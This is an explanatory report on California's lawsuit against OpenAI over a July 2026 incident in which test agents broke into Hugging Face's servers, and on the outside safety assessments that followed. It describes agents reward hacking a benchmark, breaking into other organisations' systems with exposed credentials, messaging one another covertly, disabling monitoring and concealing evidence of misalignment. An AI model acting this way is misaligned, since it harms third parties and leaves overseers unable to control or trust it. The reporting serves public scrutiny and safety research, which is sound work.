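# AI companies' safety moves after California sued OpenAI in November 2026

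## The Hugging Face hack and California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, over a cyberattack that OpenAI's own software carried out in July. The software broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though no OpenAI employee had told it to. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI is still legally responsible. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without enough protection and misled the public about it. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. On the day of the filing and in the week after it, OpenAI and senior figures in the industry announced safety measures and proposals, but it is unclear how far the lawsuit prompted them.

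### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent, as California's complaint explains the term, is software that uses an AI model and a set of tools to carry out tasks with limited human direction, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This can go on for a long time without anyone approving each step, and a developer can run hundreds of agents at once.

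Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developer or user did not intend. It can happen without a fault in the code or anything like malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an old example from a boat-racing video game, in which a program rewarded for collecting targets learned to collect the same few over and over and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. It arises in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for the results it produces. Any behavior that earns the reward becomes more likely, including shortcuts that nobody intended.

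Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* describes the July incident as an agent pursuing its objective far beyond what researchers intended. A shortcut in a boat race is harmless, but an agent that can search for security flaws may find one that involves breaking into another company's computers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* records that the company first understood the hack mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better security can address the first problem, but misalignment also calls for changes in how a company trains and monitors its models.

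### The break-in of July 2026

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agents' commands can affect. In July OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in sandboxes on several models. The test at the centre of the incident was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). To learn what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of comparable scale took part in the break-in, and the research model did most of it.

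The trouble had started earlier, during training runs in May and June, when agents that OpenAI had meant to keep offline and separate from one another began leaving messages in a shared part of its infrastructure, and some of them reached the internet. One OpenAI team noticed this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in the shared system. Security staff opened an incident the next day, fixed the weakness they knew of, rebuilt the system and let testing resume. According to OpenAI, those leading the response did not realise what the messages were or why they mattered. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages among thousands of agents.

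On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the public internet and passed them on. Over the next two days agents used the credentials, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on dozens of the company's servers and obtain a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. No employee directed the agents. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, written for Time, Perrigo (2026) reported that for several days no employee knew what the agents were doing.

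The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Xinhua reported that Hugging Face's investigation pointed to an attempt to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible, and their strategies became riskier the longer they reasoned. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then continued to pursue the goal.

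The intrusion did not raise the scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating in simpler ways. Some of them had read published material about ExploitGym describing a grader that also checks how a solver reached the answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's in-house grader did not perform.

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to its own training methods. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents searched for hidden files and probed network settings more and more often, and the training then reinforced the habit. OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the hack. The company names four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. A stronger sandbox would have contained these behaviours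 without removing them.

The direct damage was small relative to the attention the hack drew. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, applications or packages. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), he asked instead for "radical transparency", including complete records of the models' activity, and for $100 million in computing power. California did sue, and its case depends less on Hugging Face's losses than on the danger to everyone else and on what OpenAI told the public.

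### From investigation to lawsuit

In 2025, Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, and he signed a binding agreement with the company that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter, relayed this from a POLITICO report in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

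In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report on the incident. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of AI systems, published an independent investigation of the models' misalignment. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had worked on OpenAI's premises for six days to prepare it.

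Bonta's formal investigation became public in early September. He said his office had been engaged with the incident from the start and that he was also watching whether the rest of the AI industry complied with state law. On 30 September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, and he announced it the next day in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued less than seven weeks later.

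OpenAI published two further findings that Bonta later cited against it, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026, Associated Press). In early October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

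### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens the case in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiff is the People of the State of California, and the defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. The state also lists "Does 1–100", placeholder names for defendants it may identify later. It makes its factual allegations on "information and belief", the usual wording for claims that a plaintiff believes but has yet to prove.

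Bonta's central claim is that the hack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task. He also says it deliberately removed protections from them during experiments, ran them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that agents had already got out. He blames a company culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

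OpenAI's August account supports much of this. The company acknowledges that safeguards were reduced, that a team noticed the messages in late May, and that it decided to resume testing after the July outage. The main dispute is over how to characterize those facts. The state's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both deciding to disregard a warning and failing to pass it from one team to another, though the two look different in court.

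The two accounts conflict on how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. California writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI writes in its August post that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. The difference matters because inadequate monitoring is one of California's main complaints. Even by OpenAI's account, nine days passed between the first entry into Hugging Face's servers and when OpenAI connected it to its own models.

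In California law, a public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a community's shared health, safety or property. A traditional example is a factory that fouls a whole town's air. Attorney General Bonta applies the doctrine to software testing. He argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and ordinary people should not have to pay to protect themselves. His office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), makes this point at the top.

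A court has reason to order an end to a nuisance only if the danger continues, so the state relies heavily on incidents other than the one at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists those in the complaint. They involve RubyGems, a repository of code that many applications use; the German site DseWiki; the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia; and Australian government websites, from which agents took data. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. The state alleges that in some of these cases agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. Agents also obtained administrator access to important systems at OpenAI, including the one that stores its passwords and keys.

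California's **Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It protects consumers and the public as well as rival firms, and the Attorney General can enforce it. Bonta contends that OpenAI violated the law by testing a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures.

**Deception.** The deception allegation is part of the unfair-competition claim but rests on different evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to contain its models. Bonta calls those assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. In a passage that Boone quotes, Bonta writes that the company's models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that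 monitor them. To prove deception, the state would have to compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal records, most of which it does not yet have.

The state alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. The count doesn't show how severe the incidents were. OpenAI has described the Hugging Face intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that it has found, so most of the 80 were presumably milder, but nobody outside the company can check without details of each.

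Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding those details. He alleges that the company "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give detailed information on all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and only general descriptions of selected incidents. OpenAI disputes this in general terms and says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. The disagreement may matter more as the case proceeds, because the state has more power to obtain documents in a lawsuit than in an investigation.

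### What the state wants from the court

California first asks for an injunction, which would order OpenAI to stop the practices the state considers unlawful, and an order of abatement, which would require it to end the nuisance. These are the remedies most likely to change how the company works. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reported for the news site CalMatters that the state wants the court to force OpenAI to change its business practices.

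The state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a violation for every user who relied on a misleading assurance, the penalty could be enormous.

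The state also asks for restitution, meaning the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes this as restoring what individuals and organisations lost through the company's practices. Finally, California wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations, a remedy called disgorgement. Those profits may be hard to calculate. OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage, so the state would have to connect the money to the company's testing practices more broadly.

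California's lawsuit is mainly about OpenAI's testing of models before their release, whereas earlier lawsuits against the company were about a product already in public use. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, had sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June.

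### OpenAI's reply

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, responded on the day of the filing that California seemed to be targeting one company over a problem that all the major AI laboratories have identified. Pusateri added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the Attorney General's office on industry-wide safety standards.

Some evidence supports the view that the problem is general. METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If that is right, OpenAI's methods were not unusual, and a court might hesitate to treat one company's use of normal industry practice as a nuisance.

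But the reply does not address the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true. It also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem, since every major laboratory has identified it. OpenAI has called the incident "unprecedented" and a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and it could answer that the laboratories recognised the problem only after July.

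In the statement that Smalley quotes, OpenAI also lists what it has done since the hack: a detailed technical report, a separate independent report that it commissioned, notices to the organisations its agents affected, stronger safeguards across its research systems, and a framework for finding and disclosing further misalignment. OpenAI had given more detail in August, when it said it was building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It was also using much more computing power for systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had quarantined the research model and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and it promised to pace the growth of its models' capabilities when safeguards needed time to catch up. OpenAI announced these steps before Bonta's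 formal investigation became public, so the lawsuit cannot have caused them.

The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta repeated his central charge in a newsletter on 22 November, saying that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". As of 5 December, there were no public reports of a hearing or of a formal answer from OpenAI in court.

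### The moves of 16 to 22 November

While the lawsuit was in its first week, OpenAI and senior figures at OpenAI and Meta, the owner of Facebook, made three moves on AI safety:

- **16 November:** OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its safety work from inside the company.
- **22 November:** OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to how capable new models may become.
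- **22 November:** Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that humanity should not hand control to superintelligent AI, meaning AI more capable than humans in nearly every field.

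## What the four outside organisations will examine at OpenAI

The first of the three moves came on the day of the lawsuit. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's first embedded assessors, meaning outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to non-public systems or records. METR and Redwood Research had also worked inside OpenAI in August, to investigate an incident. The new assessments concern the models that OpenAI trains and uses internally, whether or not there has been an incident.

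Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against OpenAI. METR will search one large training run for misbehaviour, Transluce will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models. OpenAI calls the programme a pilot, and parts of it are still only planned.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see, which includes saved versions of models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and discussions with the staff responsible. Each assessor gets only the parts of this that OpenAI agrees are needed for its assessment. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (MPR News, 2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the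 "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September.

### Why testing just before release misses problems

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before the model's public release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is not enough. First, a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place a model runs, and testing a finished model reveals little about them. Third, a model may recognise that it is being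 tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

One of Apollo's own assessments shows the limits of pre-release testing. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol dated 9 July. Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and found no substantially higher risk of scheming than in the comparison models. The break-in at Hugging Face began the next day. Apollo's finding may still be right, because it only compared Sol with other models, and a different model did most of the hacking. But an evaluator who sees only models about to be released cannot examine a research model that stays inside the company, or the training runs where the problem started.

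### Apollo Research: whether models work against their developers

Apollo Research (2024) describes itself as an evaluation organisation focused on "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that appear to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. It was one year old in May 2024. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They want to know whether models try to subvert the methods that keep those models, or their successors, aligned and under control.

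Apollo calls this behaviour scheming when a model does it covertly to pursue goals its developers did not intend. For example, an agent may be scheming if it deletes the log of its actions so that nobody will stop it, but not if it deletes the wrong file by mistake.

Apollo and OpenAI have studied the problem together before. They stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming, and showed that models behave differently when they are aware that they are being evaluated or overseen. They also found that during reinforcement learning, a model can increasingly favour what its grader prefers over what users or OpenAI's leaders want. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to satisfy an imagined check did something similar.

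In the new pilot, Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and red teaming, which means deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

A developer would like all four claims to be true, and Apollo's task is to find out whether the evidence supports them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed this design in September, in which an evaluator tries to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, much as independent auditors do in other high-stakes industries. This makes it harder for either side to end with a vague statement that the evaluator found the company's work encouraging.

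OpenAI has divided the assessment into two stages and specified the material for the first. Apollo will get selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints from training. It will also get training data, test results, records of changes OpenAI made during training, and the behaviour that monitoring systems flagged. OpenAI will provide computing power for Apollo's own experiments and make researchers available who can explain the records.

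Apollo plans two public reports, one on the first claim, about training incentives, and one on the remaining three. Each will set out the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material.

In early December the two organisations disagreed publicly about how much of this OpenAI had accepted. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI was treating the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could still say something about the first claim. The other three concern tests, internal use and the detectability of a model's reasoning, and it is hard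 to see how Apollo could assess them from part of one training run. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result.

### Testing one of Apollo's claims

The third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To check it, an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as an attempt, and some known incidents already make that difficult.

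METR (2026) noted in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. In October, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had disabled monitoring. These incidents may already make the claim false if subversion is defined broadly. A narrower claim could still be true, for example if it covered only a particular model over a particular period, or if it excluded an agent that disabled a monitor merely because the monitor was blocking its task. But the public would learn less from a favourable finding on a narrower claim.

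Once the definition was settled, the evaluator would search the records of internal use, which could include the commands agents ran, the alerts from monitors, and the models' chains of thought. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts or answers. Developers often show users only a summary of this text. The unedited version is called the raw chain of thought.

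Finding no attempts in those records would support the claim if there was good reason to think an attempt would have shown up. Testers could check this by adding staged examples of subversion to the records and counting how many the monitors caught. One confirmed case would be decisive evidence against the claim, such as an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should hide a step from its overseers and then hid it. Gaps in the records, or alerts that nobody followed up, would be weaker evidence against it.

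Attempts could have occurred even if the evaluators found none. Suppose they read 3,000 randomly chosen records and found no attempts. By a standard statistical rule, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. If the company's agents had run a million sessions, there could still have been up to about 1,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that the evaluators would recognise every attempt they read.

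That last assumption is the weakest, because a model that hides its misbehaviour well would look the same as a model that behaves. In June, METR was somewhat reassured by how visible GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were, reasoning that a company able to catch cheating and concealment would probably also catch something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. So the value of finding no problems on the third claim depends heavily on the fourth, that reasoning about subversion would be detectable. Neither result would show how a more capable model would behave, or how the same model would behave with access to more systems.

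### Goodfire: what happens inside the models

Goodfire is a startup that works on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. When a language model answers a question, it computes an enormous quantity of numbers that no programmer wrote. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in those numbers that correspond to something meaningful, such as a concept. This could help with oversight because it doesn't depend on what a model writes about itself. A model could leave an aim out of its chain of thought, but if the aim affected its behaviour, its internal activity should contain some trace of it.

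Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and analyse models with its own software platform. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the main objective is monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses, but the passage doesn't include a team size, an end date or any plan for a final report.

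Goodfire's work is closer to specialist consulting than to an audit because the company has no stated claim to confirm or reject. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It gives outsiders less to rely on than a public report would, but it may do more for safety in the short run, since a warning about a training run is most useful to the people who can stop it.

OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Altman and other leaders spoke with the company several times over the summer about a possible acquisition or partnership, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested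 in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Cammarata's October paper, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that most of a network's individual neurons have one understandable job, contrary to the standard view. If that is right, inspecting models from the inside could be much easier than researchers had assumed.

Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer of more than $5 billion because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. It still has a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer, but it is also backed by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, which could give it the opposite incentive. Neither tie makes its technical findings wrong, but both make it more important that other researchers can check them.

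### METR: one large training run and perhaps the monitors

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes METR as a nonprofit research group. On 26 June, two weeks before the July hack, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the length of software task the model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270, far beyond what the tests can measure reliably.

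METR could read the model's raw chain of thought in June, but it worked from outside the company and focused more on the model's capabilities than on its alignment. It concluded that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are simply getting better at evading monitors. Finding that out takes deep access to internal systems.

OpenAI now intends to conduct two assessments with METR, and the plans for one are firmer than for the other. In the first, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run, the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors, and rollouts, which are step-by-step records of a model's attempts at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run and conduct experiments intended to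 draw out behaviour the model rarely shows.

These materials are most informative together. If late rollouts showed agents searching for hidden files, METR could test earlier checkpoints to see when the behaviour appeared, then read the rollouts from that point to see whether the training had rewarded it. An outside group could now find such a pattern before it led to an incident, whereas OpenAI's August investigation found one afterwards.

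Because the assessment covers only a single run, METR could miss a problem that arose in another run, including a smaller one that contributed to the same product. OpenAI's description defines the assessment by the run it covers and does not give the number of people or weeks involved. METR's findings will be subject to OpenAI's publication rules for the programme, which include a period of responsible disclosure. That usually means giving a company time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it.

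The second assessment would test OpenAI's monitoring, and the two organisations have agreed to it only preliminarily. In such tests, people or AI models try to get misbehaviour past a monitoring system under controlled conditions, and the testers record what it catches. METR has already done this once at OpenAI. Its October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, described several gaps and noted that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. Another round could show how well the new monitoring works, which would also help METR judge how much the records in the first assessment leave out.

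### Transluce: whether OpenAI's alignment tests work

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for studying how AI models behave. It will examine the tests OpenAI uses to measure alignment after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and assess how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the company's current methods. OpenAI runs fixed sets of test questions and tasks, monitors models during training and use, simulates deployment, and has auditors try to provoke misbehaviour. It acknowledges that each method has shortcomings. For example, a fixed test may not predict how a model behaves in real work, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

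According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, so the pilot should end in mid-January 2027. They will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to raw chains of thought. They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and safety case documents. Transluce can use some of its own tests and tools on the models. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace.

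Transluce can use the transcripts to check whether the tests match a model's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a model gets a near-perfect score on a test for reward hacking, but transcripts from its training show it repeatedly looking for answer files. The test would be missing something, perhaps because its tasks are too easy to be worth cheating on. If the two sources agreed, that would be some evidence the test works, though both could still miss a kind of behaviour nobody had thought to look for. Six weeks is a short time for this work. Transluce will also see only selected tests, so a good result would not necessarily apply to the rest.

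Transluce will publish a report on its methods and findings, including what further access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it. It cannot publish results about internal-only models. This exclusion is significant because the model that did most of the damage in July was an internal research model. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, the part of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees the company's safety decisions.

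Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### How the assessments relate to OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A simplified case for letting staff use a new model might have three premises: tests found no sign that the model deceives people, monitors would catch it if it did, and the model cannot reach anything it could use to do serious harm.

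An outside assessor can check whether such premises are true. Transluce's work is directly relevant to the first, because a clean test result means little if the test is poor. METR's monitoring assessment, if it goes ahead, would be relevant to the second. Apollo's claims concern both. The third premise, about containment, is the one that failed most visibly in July.

If an assessor found a premise false, the safety case would need new evidence or the company would need stronger safeguards. But "complementing" does not mean that OpenAI needs a favourable finding before it trains a model or gives it to staff, so the company could go on doing both while the assessors worked.

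### What the four assessments leave out

All four organisations study misalignment, so none of them will examine misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. OpenAI has used other outside testers for this. They assessed whether GPT-5, an earlier model, could help plan laboratory biology work and carry out cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*.

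The programme also mostly excludes ChatGPT's effects on its users. Transluce will look at tests for manipulation, which is relevant to users, but no assessor is assigned to check for the harms to users alleged in other states' lawsuits.

No one has a clear assignment to test the sandboxes, network restrictions and password storage that are supposed to limit the damage when a model misbehaves. METR's monitoring assessment comes closest, but monitoring can only alert staff to an agent's escape, not prevent it.

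The assessments also don't cover how OpenAI makes decisions. Staff had warning signs before the July hack but did not recognise what they meant, and a better alignment test would not have fixed that. Apollo stresses the importance of company procedures, but none of its four claims is about what staff do after a monitor raises an alert or who has the authority to stop a test.

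## How independent the assessors are

OpenAI chose the four organisations, decides what they may see, and can ask them to remove confidential material before they publish. In September, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators much freer access. Apollo and Transluce have published some of the terms they accepted, which show where OpenAI could influence a finding.

### The promises of September

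After details of the Hugging Face hack came out, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with access comparable to that of its own researchers, including access to internal discussions. Mowshowitz recounts that Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

The pledges were part of a wider call by AI company leaders to pace the development of the most advanced models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Apollo welcomed the pledges at the end of the month but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight when deciding what to build.

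OpenAI gave some of the details on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the document lists four areas to assess and seven principles for assessing them. In it, OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and asks developers to name the relevant risks, conditions and assumptions. "This model is safe" would not qualify, but "Our monitors catch most attempts by this model to delete its logs during internal use" would come much closer.

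The first area is safety cases. OpenAI wanted assessors to check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether training methods reward deception. The second area is safeguards. Assessors would try jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions, and check whether the safeguards stop a model from giving people new capabilities in cyberattacks or biology. OpenAI also wanted realistic tests of how agents interact with sandboxes and access controls. The November programme covers parts of the first area but not the sandbox tests.

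The document also gave AI companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them and let the companies request redactions. So OpenAI had announced two of the main limits on publication almost eight weeks before it named the assessors.

When OpenAI named the assessors, it said the programme met commitments it had made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but he notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, which he considers much stronger, and he suspects the company is retreating from it. The programme could satisfy the accord and still break the pledge. Koch (2026) argues in a Fortune opinion piece that the White House generally wants AI companies to police themselves. It may therefore not press OpenAI to go further.

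Anthropic has carried out at least part of what it pledged by giving METR internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. MPR News reports that the findings worried people in the field, and that some called for new regulation of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same.

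Outsiders at Anthropic were able to reach an uncomfortable conclusion and publish it. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the conclusion. Access to data for one assessment is also much less than the access an employee has.

### Who decides what the assessors see

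OpenAI and each assessor agree on how much access the assessor gets. Transluce can request more during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will disclose any refusals and explain how they affected its conclusions. That gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse without good cause, although readers will learn of a refusal only after the six weeks are over.

The dispute with Apollo in early December was about the same power. Alex Meinke complained about the narrow scope. According to Faisal, Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that the complaint misrepresented the "initial access" the company had intended to give. The word "initial" suggests that more access could follow, but Apollo has only four months, and access that arrives in the third month would leave little time for experiments. Nightingale wrote in a memo that OpenAI is offering less than it announced in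 November, and that the offer is "insufficient to assess the claims" Apollo is supposed to test.

Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. Apollo has a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Meinke's statement was an early use of that right, but it means Apollo now has to negotiate for more access with people it has just criticised in public.

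### Approval of staff and payment

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, because a person with access to unreleased models could leak them or sell what they learned. But a company could also use a broad reading of "confidentiality" to keep out a well-informed critic, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this. OpenAI's rules for the programme also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually restrict how soon someone can move between an assessor and the company it assesses.

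Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious financial pressure, but it still needs OpenAI's cooperation. It hopes to embed its evaluators in AI companies on a larger scale, and the two sides will need to agree on new terms for the fuller assessment they intend for early 2027. Fewer companies might let in an evaluator known for harsh reports. Financial auditors face a similar problem, but companies that need an audit by law can't go without one, while OpenAI could end its pilot and not bring in another evaluator.

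### Contact with employees and internal messages

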